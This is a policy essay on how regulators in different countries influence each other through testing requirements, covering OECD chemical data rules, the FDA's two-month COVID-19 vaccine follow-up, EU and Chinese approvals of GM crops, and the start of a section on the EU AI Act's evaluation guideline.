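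The final text, the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Minimum Pre-Marketing Set of Data* (1982), largely follows the American proposal. The binding part requires sufficient information for "a meaningful assessment of hazard", without defining what is sufficient. The OECD only recommends the minimum set, which includes a repeated-dose study of 14 to 28 days and a test on fish of at least 96 hours. The text says the set "can serve" as a basis for a first assessment, although other members had wanted "shall serve". It also allows countries to consider economic factors when deciding how much testing to require.

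As a compromise, von Marschall had suggested making the minimum set binding whenever a country's own law called for tests. That wouldn't have required Congress to act, but the OECD didn't adopt it.

The recommendation still had some influence, though less than the OECD claims in its own history of the programme. The OECD writes that most members began to set up notification systems as a result of the 1982 decision, but by von Marschall's count ten members already had chemical control laws and at least three others had drafted them.

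Japan's 1986 amendment is better evidence. The ILO Encyclopaedia attributes it partly to the OECD's minimum set of tests and the wish to lower trade barriers, and partly to solvents found in groundwater across the country. The environment ministry's outline mentions only the groundwater. The pollution explains why Japan extended its controls to persistent chemicals that don't accumulate in animals, and the OECD's work could explain the choice of tests. Japanese law, as amended to 2005, requires ministries to consider international trends when choosing tests, so they can follow other countries without a binding treaty.

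### Why sharing data was easier

Mutual acceptance of data required almost nothing of a country that demanded few tests. The United States could agree to it without amending its law, and American exporters could use tests from American laboratories to sell in Europe. But the minimum set would have imposed costs on every American company with a new chemical, including those that never exported. Europe could accept foreign data without weakening its base set.

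Members could also check whether the others were keeping to the agreement. They inspect their own laboratories, and inspectors from other countries evaluate each national inspection programme every ten years. A company can tell the OECD if a country rejects a study it should have accepted. It would be harder to show that a country had failed to obtain "sufficient information", since the members never agreed what that meant.

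Sharing test results also made free riding easier. American law required companies to hand over any safety data they had, so when a chemical had already been tested for Europe, the EPA received the results. Von Marschall thought the stricter countries would eventually need some kind of compensation. The European directive addressed the same problem between companies by letting a later seller use an earlier seller's studies only with written permission.

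Von Marschall also expected mutual acceptance to lose much of its value without a common set of tests. That seems too pessimistic. Two countries can save money on any test that both require, even if one also requires several others, though they save nothing on tests that only one requires.

### What mutual acceptance saves

OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that its whole chemical safety programme saves governments and companies about €309 million a year. Business at OECD's *Chemicals Committee* page, which lists the group's priorities for 2025, still cites this figure. Most of the savings come from pesticides, which cost about €21.5 million each to test. The OECD attributes only about €40 million to mutual acceptance of data on new industrial chemicals.

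The OECD based that figure on data from 2016 to 2018. It assumed that companies introduce about 332 new chemicals a year in each of three regions, and that testing costs an average of €169,531 per chemical. It estimated from a survey of companies that, without common methods, each of the other two regions would reject 30% of the data. Companies would then have to repeat the equivalent of 60% of the original tests, at a cost of about €102,000 per chemical, or €34 million a year. The OECD's figure is higher than this because the OECD calculated a joint saving for mutual acceptance and for computer predictions that replace some tests, then divided it between the two in proportion to their costs.

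The estimated saving depends heavily on the assumption that regulators would reject 30% of foreign data without the agreement. If they would reject only 10%, the saving falls to about €11 million, and if they would reject 60%, it rises to about €68 million. The OECD considers 30% conservative, but nobody can observe what regulators would have done without the agreement. The estimate covers only testing costs, so it can't show whether the tests made chemicals safer.

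### REACH, South Korea and the American reform

The 1979 directive mostly exempted chemicals already on the market. In 2006 the EU replaced its system with REACH, a regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. In the amended text (European Union, 2015), REACH's aims include a high level of protection and the free movement of chemicals.

Before the EU adopted REACH, some Americans worried that its requirements would spread. In *Will the United States Let the European Union Regulate our Chemicals Industry*, a paper for a free-market group, Ciesla (2002) accused the EU of using the OECD to gain economic dominance. She objected that the EU's planned rules would make exporters test for hazard, meaning the harm a chemical could do, rather than for risk, which also depends on how people use it.

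Companies must register any chemical they make in the EU or import into it in quantities of a tonne or more a year, and they must provide more data for larger quantities. The EU adapted this graduated system from its 1979 directive, but the duty to register older chemicals was new. A company can usually start selling a new chemical three weeks after registering it, unless the European Chemicals Agency finds the registration incomplete. The EU has a much shorter wait than the United States but requires much more testing.

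In 2013 South Korea passed a law, often called K-REACH, that closely resembles the EU's in several ways. It requires more data for larger quantities, has companies registering the same chemical submit data together, and lets a foreign manufacturer appoint a local representative. But South Korea had been reviewing new chemicals since the early 1990s. Its 2013 law was stricter than REACH on new chemicals, since it covered even quantities below a tonne, but milder on older ones, because at first companies had to register only those on a government list. In 2018 South Korea extended registration to all older chemicals above a tonne a year, as the EU had done.

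South Korea also had its own reason to legislate. In 2011, officials linked household humidifier disinfectants to fatal lung disease. The European law probably had more influence on the Korean law's content than on the decision to pass it.

The American reform of 2016 drew less on European law. Congress kept the 90-day period, but the EPA now has to make a formal decision on a chemical's risk before a company can manufacture it. REACH doesn't require officials to approve each new chemical, so Congress didn't copy this provision from it. Congress had made much the same change for drugs in 1962, when it ended automatic approval. The 2016 reform also made it easier for the EPA to order tests, but it didn't adopt a base set of tests.

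Between 2017 and 2022, the EPA typically finished less than 10% of its reviews within 90 days, according to a 2023 GAO report. The EPA blamed a lack of staff and money. *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025) reports that GAO later blamed the agency's lack of a standard review process. American companies now often wait longer than they did under the 1976 act, and they still have no fixed set of tests to complete.

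## The two-month rule for COVID-19 vaccines

In October 2020 the FDA asked companies to follow the volunteers in their large COVID-19 vaccine trials for a median of at least two months after full vaccination before it would authorise a vaccine for emergency use. Like the rules on long-term toxicity tests, this request set the length of testing. China and Russia were already using vaccines without such data, and India approved one in January 2021. Britain and the EU had two months of data when they authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, but neither had adopted the American rule.

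### What the FDA asked for

An emergency use authorisation allows people to use a medicine that the FDA hasn't fully approved. By law, the agency only has to find it reasonable to believe that the product may work, that its benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate alternative is available. In *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), the FDA asked for more evidence because millions of healthy people would take the vaccines. A large trial had to show that the vaccine prevented at least 50% of cases, with a margin of error that ruled out anything below about 30%. The FDA also wanted about five severe cases in the placebo group, to check that the vaccine didn't make the disease worse. The two-month follow-up was in addition to this pass-or-fail standard.

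The guidance wasn't legally binding, and a company could propose another approach. But the officials who issued the guidance would also decide on the company's application, so the company had good reason to follow it.

The FDA required a median follow-up of at least two months. *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (Krause and Gruber, 2020) explains that at least half of the people who received the vaccine had to have at least two months of follow-up. Suppose five volunteers had their last dose 20, 40, 61, 80 and 100 days ago. The median, or middle value, is 61 days, so the trial meets the requirement, although researchers have followed two of the five for less than six weeks. If the FDA had required two months for every volunteer, the company would have had to wait another 41 days.

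When a trial qualifies therefore depends on how fast the company recruits. If 30,000 volunteers get their second dose at a steady 1,000 a day from 1 September, the middle volunteer gets it in mid-September and the trial qualifies in mid-November. If the company adds another 14,000 volunteers at the same rate in October, both dates fall a week later, unless it can leave the added volunteers out of the count. Pfizer enlarged its trial from 30,000 to 44,000 people, according to Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020).

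### Why two months

Krause and Gruber, who worked in the FDA's vaccine office, defended the two-month rule on grounds of safety and efficacy. Harmful reactions that a vaccine could plausibly have caused generally begin within six weeks, and two months leaves time for doctors to notice and examine them. Some early antibodies peak within two to four weeks, so a vaccine could look excellent at first and then stop working. A substantial loss of protection might start to show in the second month. They called two months the shortest follow-up that could give some confidence that protection would be more than very short-lived.

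The FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data before it fully approves a vaccine, and Krause and Gruber accepted that new technologies could justify a longer wait for COVID-19 vaccines too. They settled on two months because of the pandemic and long experience of when vaccine reactions appear. The FDA intended the guidance to last only as long as the public health emergency. It reissued the guidance in February 2021, in May as *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021), and in March 2022.

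Following vaccinated people for two months, or even four, isn't enough to find very rare reactions. Suppose researchers have watched 10,000 vaccinated people for two months. If a reaction affects one person in 1,000 within six weeks, they should see about ten cases. If it affects one in 100,000, they have about a 10% chance of seeing even one. Watching the same people for longer wouldn't help, because the reaction would already have happened. The researchers would need to watch more people, which in practice is possible only once the public starts using the vaccine.

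### The companies' pledge and the White House

President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November 2020. The Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis investigated the dispute that followed and reported in 2022. Stephen Hahn, then head of the FDA, told the subcommittee that the agency chose the two-month minimum in the summer, after reviewing the literature and its own experience. Officials informally told the companies about it while they were still designing their large trials.

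In September nine vaccine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, pledged to apply for emergency authorisation only "after demonstrating safety and efficacy through a Phase 3 clinical study", the large final test in people. The pledge reassured each company that the other eight wouldn't apply before they had results from such a trial. But it set no minimum follow-up period, so a company could have kept it with one month's follow-up. No Russian or Chinese company signed.

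The FDA sent its draft guidance to the White House the same month. WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House* reports that White House officials objected to the two-month rule, and that one told the Associated Press there was "no clinical or medical reason" for it. On 23 September Trump said of the guidance, "We may or may not approve it." The New York Times' *White House Blocks New Coronavirus Vaccine Guidelines* reports that he could hold it up partly because of a 2019 executive order on guidance documents.

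Hahn refused to change the text because he thought the press would report any change and people would trust the vaccines less. On 6 October the FDA published the criteria anyway, in an appendix to the papers for a meeting of its outside advisers. The White House approved the formal guidance shortly afterwards, and Trump called it "another political hit job".

Two administration officials said in KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020) that the guidance had only gone through the usual review. That's hard to reconcile with Hahn's testimony, or with the official who had confirmed to the Associated Press the day before that the guidance had been blocked.

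The delay made little difference to the companies, which already knew the rule. Moderna had agreed to wait until late November at the earliest, according to Fierce Pharma's *After White House seeks to block tougher COVID-19 vaccine guidelines* (2020). Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's vaccine division, said publication was meant to show the public what the agency required. Publication also mattered for other governments, which can't easily copy a rule that officials have shared only with companies.

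### What other regulators required

The World Health Organization (WHO) was the first to publicly propose a longer wait. It lists vaccines for emergency use so that UN agencies can buy them and countries without large regulators can rely on its assessment. Its draft criteria, *Points to consider for manufacturers of COVID19 vaccines* (2020), were open for comment until 8 October. Krause and Gruber report that the draft required three months of efficacy follow-up. During the dispute with the White House, Marks sent the WHO's proposal to Hahn and remarked that the FDA could be called less stringent. American officials were therefore using an international draft to defend their own rule. The WHO published its criteria in November, according to its regulatory update (WHO, 2020).

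The European Medicines Agency (EMA) acted later and asked for a shorter period. Its medicines committee adopted EMA (2020), a paper on what it would want before approving a COVID-19 vaccine, on 16 November, a week after Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked. According to RAPS (2020), a professional society for people who work in regulation, the agency wanted six weeks of safety data after vaccination, and then at least a year of further follow-up. European officials could have asked for two months without delaying Pfizer, which was days from reaching that point. Their choice of six weeks suggests they made their own judgement about when side effects appear.

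Britain authorised the vaccine under regulation 174 of its Human Medicines Regulations 2012, which allows the temporary supply of an unlicensed medicine to deal with, among other things, the spread of a disease. The regulation sets no minimum follow-up period. The British regulator examined results as the company produced them, instead of waiting for a complete application.

The pandemic affected all of these bodies at about the same time, so the dates alone don't show that any of them followed the FDA. Their different numbers make direct copying less likely, but the FDA's example may still have encouraged them to ask for some follow-up.

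### One trial and three authorisations

Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech began their large trial in late July. They had planned a first look at the results after 32 cases of COVID-19 but dropped that plan after talks with the FDA. By the time they looked, there were 94 cases. Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* (2022) describes how Pfizer then waited another 11 days to collect the safety data that the FDA had requested, along with more evidence of efficacy.

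| 2020 | Event | Days after the first efficacy result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | First efficacy result | 0 |
| 18 November | Pfizer announces that it has reached the two-month median | 9 |
| 20 November | Pfizer applies to the FDA | 11 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the vaccine | 23 |
| 11 December | The United States authorises it | 32 |
| 21 December | The EU authorises it | 42 |

Two of the three regulators set a minimum follow-up period. The EU's was the shorter, but the EU was the last of the three to authorise the vaccine. The order of the decisions depended on how long officials took to review the data. The American authorisation came 32 days after the efficacy result. Pfizer took 11 of those days to apply, and the FDA's review took the other 21.

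Pfizer collected two months of data because the FDA wanted them, and every regulator could then use them. This resembles company-led following, since no European rule required the extra two and a half weeks or so. But it cost Pfizer nothing extra to send the same results to London and to Amsterdam, where the EMA is based. The other governments benefited from the American rule without having to decide whether they agreed with it. Finding out whether they agreed would require a company to offer them a vaccine with only five weeks of follow-up, which Pfizer never did.

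Governments did press one another to speed up their reviews. When Hahn told Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, of the British decision, Meadows summoned him and Marks to his office the same day. According to press reports, Meadows later demanded that Hahn resign if the FDA didn't authorise the vaccine by the end of 11 December. In Europe, the EMA moved its decision meeting from 29 to 21 December after Germany and others called for a faster decision, according to Medical Xpress (2020). By then the trial had reached the two-month mark, so none of this pressure shortened the testing.

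### Countries that didn't wait

China began giving its vaccines to selected groups, such as medical workers and border staff, under an emergency programme in July 2020. Its manufacturers were only starting their large trials, which they ran mostly abroad because China had too few infections to test a vaccine at home. Russia registered Sputnik V on 11 August, after trials in 76 people but before its large trial began. India authorised Covaxin, made by the Indian company Bharat Biotech, on 3 January 2021. Its large trial was well under way but had no efficacy result yet, so India authorised the vaccine in "clinical trial mode", which meant recipients had to sign a consent form.

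All three countries were lucky that the vaccines worked. Results from Sputnik V's large trial, reported in February 2021, showed 91.6% efficacy, and Covaxin's later showed about 78%. Sinopharm, one of the Chinese manufacturers, reported about 79% for its main vaccine.

Russia gained less time than the dates suggest, because it had few doses to give in the autumn and began mass vaccination only in December, the same month as Britain. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) even dates the first dose outside a trial to Britain's on 8 December, which overlooks the Chinese and Russian programmes. China had little to gain at home because it had largely stopped the virus from spreading.

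Early approval didn't lead to early recognition abroad. The WHO listed the Pfizer vaccine on 31 December 2020, 29 days after Britain authorised it. It listed Sinopharm's in May 2021 and Covaxin that November, ten months after India's approval. The WHO has never listed Sputnik V, and the EU never authorised it, although Hungary used it under national rules. Brazil's regulator at first refused imports of Sputnik V and Covaxin.

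Skipping the two-month wait was only part of the reason the Russian vaccine and Covaxin met resistance abroad. WHO inspectors also found problems at a Russian factory, and Brazil objected to Covaxin partly because of how Bharat Biotech made it. A government that approves a vaccine early may also supervise factories less strictly, so these cases don't show how much each factor mattered.

The countries that approved vaccines early still exported many doses. China sent more than a billion doses abroad in 2021, and around 70 countries authorised Sputnik V, though Russia delivered far fewer doses than it had promised. Rich countries had ordered most of the early supply of Western vaccines, so many governments had to choose between a vaccine with less evidence and no vaccine. A country that skips a test can find customers more easily when tested products are scarce.

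The effect on public trust is harder to measure. In a poll by Russia's Levada Centre in February 2021, about six in ten people said they weren't willing to take Sputnik V, even though the efficacy result had come out earlier that month. In India, some doctors at a large Delhi hospital asked for the AstraZeneca vaccine instead of Covaxin, and gave the missing data from Covaxin's unfinished trial as their reason. The Russian poll is weaker evidence, since many Russians were wary of vaccines and of their government before August 2020.

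### What the wait cost

Watson and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in 185 countries and territories during the first year of vaccination, so even a short delay could have led to many deaths. The economist Garett Jones claimed that releasing a vaccine a few weeks earlier would probably have saved at least 100,000 Americans. Hot Air's *How many Americans died because the FDA delayed the COVID vaccines* (2022) quotes a journalist who replied that this would have required starting vaccinations six to eight weeks earlier, by the end of October. He doubted that the FDA could have shortened its review by more than a week, or that Pfizer would have had many doses ready by then.

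Marginal Revolution's *How many lives will be saved if the FDA had moved faster?* (2020) uses a simpler method, multiplying 2,000 deaths a day by 30 days to estimate that a month's delay causes 60,000 American deaths. By the same method, the 11 days that Pfizer waited after its first result caused 22,000 deaths. This assumes that starting vaccination a day later delays the whole recovery by a day, and that the death rate stays the same.

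Critics objected that a vaccine takes months to reach everyone, so a slightly earlier start would have saved few people at first. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Math of FDA Delay* (2020) calls this true but irrelevant. Whether it's irrelevant depends on whether factories or clinics limit the rollout. Suppose factories make a million doses a day. If clinics can give only a million a day, an 11-day wait makes everyone 11 days late. But if clinics can work much faster, they can give the 11 million doses stockpiled during the wait almost at once. Only those 11 million people lose any time, about five or six days on average. At the end of December, American clinics had given fewer than 3 million of the more than 12 million doses delivered, which supports the assumption of a full 11-day delay.

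The estimate of 22,000 could be too high, because Pfizer may have needed some of those days to finish its application anyway. But the rule may also have delayed the first result, since Pfizer had less reason to look early at 32 cases when it couldn't apply until late November. In that case the estimate is too low. Pfizer had once expected a result in late October. If it had announced one on 27 October and applied the same day, the application would have come 24 days earlier, which by the same method would have saved 48,000 lives.

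Pfizer could also have saved time by recruiting volunteers earlier, without a shorter rule. If every volunteer had joined on 27 July, when the trial began, they would all have had their second dose on 17 August and reached two months of follow-up on 17 October. A larger effort to recruit people early would have cost money, but it would not have reduced the amount of safety data.

Public trust was probably the strongest reason to keep the two-month wait. Suppose vaccines prevented a million American deaths in their first year, in proportion to the number of people who took them. If dropping the wait saved 22,000 lives but deterred 2.2% of those people from getting vaccinated, the gain would disappear. Nobody knows how many people it would have deterred, and the number probably also depends on when officials chose the length of the wait. If the FDA had decided in the summer on six weeks, few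 people would have noticed, but by October the president was publicly attacking the two-month rule, and a shorter one would have looked like a concession to him.

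## Genetically modified crops and the division into two camps

Governments disagreed about whether genetically modified (GM) crops needed special approval at all, whereas drug and chemical regulators mostly disagreed about how much testing to require. The United States decided in 1986 that its existing laws were enough. The European Community passed a separate law in 1990 and later stopped approving new crops for more than five years. Most other countries ended up closer to one side or the other, but exporters often had to satisfy both. European or Chinese officials could therefore influence when American farmers got a new seed.

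### Old laws and a new one

Scientists make a GM crop by changing a plant's genes directly, often by inserting a gene from another species. Most GM crops survive a weedkiller, make a protein that kills insects, or both. In June 1986 the Reagan administration published a policy based on the principle that a plant's risks depend on its traits, not on how it was bred. The Department of Agriculture would check whether a new plant could become a pest, the EPA would regulate insecticides that the plants produce, and the FDA would regulate food. In 1992 the FDA decided that most GM foods didn't need its approval before sale, although companies normally consult it.

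The European directive of 1990 regulated organisms by how they were bred, so any GM organism needed approval before it could be sold, however harmless its new trait. A company applied in one member country, whose officials had 90 days to assess the crop, and the other members then had 60 days to object. Both limits applied to the officials' review, not to how long a crop had to be tested. If a member objected, the governments had to vote, which could take much longer.

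The first large shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe in late 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. *Challenges and opportunities in the regulatory landscape of genetically modified crops* (Garcia-Alonso, Alcalde and colleagues, 2025) attributes Europeans' distrust of official assurances about GM crops to such food scares. The EU approved no new GM crop after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain. The EU passed those rules in 2003 and approved a GM sweet maize in May 2004.

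No law had imposed the halt, and it had no stated length. Companies therefore could not know when it would end, as they could under a minimum testing period, and no amount of testing could have ended it.

Approval has remained slow. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues, most of whom work for seed companies or their trade association, report that import applications take four years on average, while most other countries take a year or two to approve a crop for planting. Member governments still often fail to agree. They voted on one crop in December 2025 and again in January 2026 without a sufficient majority for or against it (European Commission, 2026). The Commission then approved it by itself in March.

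### Ninety days of feeding rats

In 2013 the EU began requiring companies to feed rodents the whole GM food, such as maize, for 90 days and compare them with animals that ate the ordinary kind. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses the crops, had recommended this study only when earlier tests left a doubt. The new rule required it for every crop with a single new genetic modification, as EFSA explains.

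The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 503/2013* (2013) gives the reasons. Officials hadn't managed to define how much doubt should trigger the study, and some national food authorities wanted the study every time. The Commission also hoped to improve consumer confidence. It required the study only "for the time being". Garcia-Alonso and colleagues call the motive political rather than scientific, because the rule was meant to help member governments agree, and the Commission's explanation largely supports them.

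The rule also came seven months after a French team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini reported more tumours in rats that ate a GM maize called NK603 for two years. Agence Europe's *EuropaBio unhappy that Commission sticking by 90-day GM food and feed trials* links the two events. But a 90-day study is much too short to test a claim about tumours that develop over two years, so the rule makes more sense as reassurance than as an answer to Séralini.

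EFSA and several national authorities rejected Séralini's study, partly because it used only ten rats of each sex in each group. If half of all rats got tumours whatever they ate, the chance that at least 70% of a group would get them would be about 17% in a group of ten and about 0.3% in a group of fifty. The journal later retracted the paper, and another journal republished it.

The Commission funded two research projects to assess the value of such studies. GRACE's *Final Report Summary* describes four 90-day rat trials and a one-year trial of MON810, an insect-resistant maize. G-TwYST ran two 90-day trials of NK603 and a longer one that checked for general damage after one year and cancer after two. The projects' joint policy brief, *Animal Feeding Studies for GMO Risk Assessment* (2018), reports no sign of a health risk in any of these trials. Even Testbiotech, a German group critical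 of genetic engineering, accepts in *Feeding study with genetically engineered maize NK603* that the NK603 study gave no evidence of harm to the rats.

The two teams concluded that once researchers have compared the plant's genes, growth and composition with those of an ordinary variety, a feeding study adds very little unless they have a particular danger to look for. The teams saw no need to keep the study compulsory, but would still allow it when an earlier test raised a concern. A French project, GMO90+, agreed, according to slides on EFSA's website.

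This evidence is stronger support for the safety of the two kinds of maize than for the claim that the test is useless. Both crops had already passed European assessments. Researchers had no dangerous crops to test, so they couldn't measure how often a 90-day study catches one that the other tests miss. Inf'OGM, a French news service critical of GM crops, also reports complaints about conflicts of interest among GRACE's members. Still, anyone who wants every company to run the study ought to be able to name something it has found, and the teams couldn't do so after several years of expensive trials.

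The Commission was supposed to publish a review of the requirement by the end of June 2016. It kept the requirement, which annoyed the biotechnology industry, and Re-Imagine Europa's *The Future of Biotech* (2026) still cites it as an example of a rule to streamline. EFSA has even made companies repeat the study. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues describe a maize, TC1507, that the EU approved in 2004 based partly on a 2002 rat study. When new varieties bred from TC1507 came up for approval in 2015, EFSA asked for another rat study because the old one didn't meet its 2014 guidance.

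The 90-day rat study is a condition of market access, but it's hard to find a government that copied the requirement from Europe. China, for example, had published its own standard method for such studies of GM food in 2006.

### The treaty, and the countries that chose a side

The Cartagena Protocol gave the European approach international support. Governments agreed on this UN treaty in January 2000, and it came into force in September 2003. A company that wants to send GM seed to a member country for the first time must notify the government there, which has 270 days to decide. Missing the deadline doesn't count as consent. A government may refuse a crop when the science is uncertain.

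The United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Chile and Uruguay negotiated together to limit the treaty. They won a much weaker procedure for grain that people or animals will eat, which makes up most of the trade. A government that approves such a crop must post the decision on a shared website, and importing countries then apply their own laws. More than 170 parties have joined the treaty, but the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia have not.

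A UN programme helped more than a hundred governments draft laws to carry out the protocol. A poor country with an approval system like Europe's may therefore have got it from the treaty and its advisers, without pressure from Europe.

African governments also worried about losing sales to Europe. In 2002, when a drought had left more than two million Zambians short of food, their government refused American maize that might be genetically modified. Officials feared that it could harm people who ate little else, that farmers would plant some of the grain, and that Europe might then reject Zambian exports. Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted GM maize once it was milled, because milled maize can't grow. Zambia refused even milled maize, so fear for its exports can't be the whole explanation, and the government gave more prominence to the health risk.

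According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States later argued that the European halt had encouraged developing countries to restrict GM crops. The EU replied that it was defending every country's right to assess the risks first. The American claim is plausible for countries that sold a lot of food to Europe, but the United States made it as a party to a lawsuit.

The large grain exporters had more to gain from GM crops, and less to lose in Europe than one might expect, because the EU had approved imports of the main GM soybean in 1996, before the halt. Argentine farmers could therefore plant it and keep selling to European feed mills. In Brazil, courts blocked GM soybeans from 1998, but farmers in the south smuggled in Argentine seed, and the government legalised their harvest in 2003.

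Argentina sided with the United States in court, but the timing of its own approvals depended partly on the EU. From the late 1990s until about 2012, it generally waited for the EU to approve a crop before approving it, even when its own scientists had already cleared it.

### What the trade panel condemned

The United States and Canada brought a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003, and Argentina joined them. They challenged the general halt on approvals, the delays in approving particular crops, and the bans that six member countries had kept on crops the EU had already approved. The Oakland Institute, a campaigning research group, points out that they didn't challenge the European approval law itself.

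The panel reported in September 2006, and neither side appealed. According to a trade-press report reposted by Our World Is Not for Sale, the panel found that the EU had applied a general halt on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003, which broke its duty to complete approval procedures without undue delay. The Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules-based system* adds that the panel found undue delay in 24 of 27 individual applications. The panel allowed a government the time it reasonably needed to assess a crop, but didn't accept that the EU could stop deciding applications while it wrote better rules.

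The six countries' bans failed on other grounds. According to WTO (2006), the countries hadn't based the bans on proper risk assessments, so the panel presumed that the bans lacked sufficient scientific evidence. The EU's own scientific committees had already judged the risks acceptable.

The panel didn't decide whether GM crops were safe, or whether a country could require approval before sale. It also left open whether international law includes a general precautionary principle, which would let governments act before the science is settled. The EU cited the Cartagena Protocol, but the panel declined to apply it because the countries that brought the case weren't bound by it.

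A country could therefore set a minimum testing period without breaking the rule on delay, as long as its officials made a decision once they had the results. If the test were required for food safety, the country would still need scientific grounds for it. The findings of GRACE and G-TwYST could weaken the EU's defence if an exporter ever challenged the 90-day study.

The ruling changed little in practice. Canada settled in 2009 in return for regular talks on approvals, which were still taking place in December 2025 (Global Affairs Canada, 2026). In 2015 the EU let its members ban the planting of approved GM crops without having to show that the crops were dangerous, and more than half did so.

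### Maize that China hadn't approved

Syngenta, a Swiss seed company, spent 15 years and more than $100 million developing Viptera, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Viptera is a maize with a trait called MIR162 that protects it against several kinds of caterpillar. American officials cleared it in 2010. Syracuse Law Review's *Syngenta Settles U.S. Corn Litigation* reports that Syngenta applied to China for import approval the same year. The company didn't wait for an answer, and farmers first planted Viptera in 2011. In November 2013 China began to reject American maize that contained the trait. It announced its approval of the trait in December 2014, during trade talks with the United States, which suggests that the timing didn't depend on science alone.

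Most of the farmers who later sued Syngenta had never planted Viptera. They suffered because American grain stores mix the harvests of many farms. If 3% of farmers grow a new maize variety and a store buys from 100 farms chosen at random, the chance that none of its grain contains the new trait is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The farmers say China turned away 131 million bushels, about 3.3 million tonnes. A filing in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas cites a grain-trade estimate of $1 billion to $2.9 billion in losses by early 2014. Lawyers for about 350,000 growers later claimed as much as $13 billion, according to GMWatch's *Syngenta settles Minnesota corn contamination suit in trial*.

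The rejected maize was less than 1% of the American harvest, so most of the claimed loss came from a lower price for the rest. A loss of $3 billion spread over a harvest of nearly 14 billion bushels is about 21 cents a bushel. But the average price fell by more than $2 a bushel that season as the harvest recovered from a drought, and it's hard to tell how much of that fall was due to China. Syngenta blamed market forces and pointed out that China had bought little American maize when Viptera went on sale.

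In June 2017 a jury awarded Kansas farmers $217.7 million. That September, Syngenta agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle the farmers' claims. Reuters' *ADM, Cargill still pursue Syngenta over China GMO corn rejections* (2017) puts that sum at more than half of Syngenta's annual profits. The final settlement, $1.51 billion, also covered grain handlers and ethanol plants. Syngenta admitted no fault and settled before an appeal court had ruled on whether a seed company must wait for foreign approval.

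China had no authority over American planting, and the United States hadn't copied any Chinese rule. MPR News' *Syngenta settles U.S. farmer lawsuits in China corn trade case* (2017) reports Syngenta's argument that China shouldn't have an effective veto over the seeds American farmers choose. But American negligence law gave China something close to a veto, because a company that launched a seed before China approved imports now risked having to compensate every maize farmer in the country. Dow had American clearance for its Enlist E3 soybean in 2014, but the full launch didn't come until 2019, after China and the Philippines had approved imports.

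Here, companies follow another country's timetable, and the effect is unusually strong because an American grain store can't easily keep a new maize out of shipments to Shanghai. An AI developer can block users in one country if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model for anyone to download.

China also required the exporting country to approve a crop first, so its review generally ended later than the American one. China set no reliable limit on how long its review would take, so seed companies couldn't plan for a known delay as they could with a minimum testing period.

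A government can also make its approval of a crop conditional on an importer's approval. In 2020 Argentina approved a drought-tolerant wheat on condition that Brazil, its main customer, agreed to import it. Brazil accepted flour made from the wheat in November 2021, and Argentina allowed the wheat to go on sale the following May.

### Europe and Africa change their rules

Gene editing can make small changes to a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2015 Argentina began exempting some gene-edited crops from its GM rules, and several other countries followed. In 2018, however, the EU's highest court ruled that the EU's GM law covered gene-edited crops.

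The EU has now reversed part of that. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2025, and the European Parliament adopted the new regulation on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). The rules apply from July 2028. Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through ordinary breeding will count as conventional once officials verify them, so they won't need the 90-day study. Plants with larger changes will still need a risk assessment and approval. Plants edited to survive weedkillers or make insecticides will too, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*.

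For the smaller changes, the EU has come much closer to the American principle of 1986, under which regulators judge the plant rather than the method used to make it. The European Commission says it wanted to support innovation and competitiveness. The old rule was also hard to enforce because laboratories often can't tell a small edit from a natural mutation, which makes it hard for an importing country to turn away edited crops.

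Some African governments have also changed their policies. Kenya banned GM imports in November 2012, citing Séralini's rat study, and President William Ruto lifted the ban in October 2022, during a severe drought. Opponents went to court, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal suspended Ruto's decision while it considered their case.

Nigeria approved an insect-resistant cowpea in 2019 and a GM maize in 2024. Its farmers grow both crops mainly for the domestic market, and the EU had already banned Nigerian dried beans in 2015 over pesticide residues, so the country had few European sales to lose.

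## The European Union's AI Act and its twenty-working-day guideline

Unlike GM crops, AI models don't need the EU's approval before they can be sold. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the dangers themselves. The Act doesn't say how long this should take, but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 suggests at least twenty working days for most evaluations. Since then, outside evaluators have usually had less time than that, and no country outside the EU appears to have put the figure into law.

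### Duties without an approval

The AI Act has one set of rules for "high-risk" systems, which are AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical care. It has another for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest rules for models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected the rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

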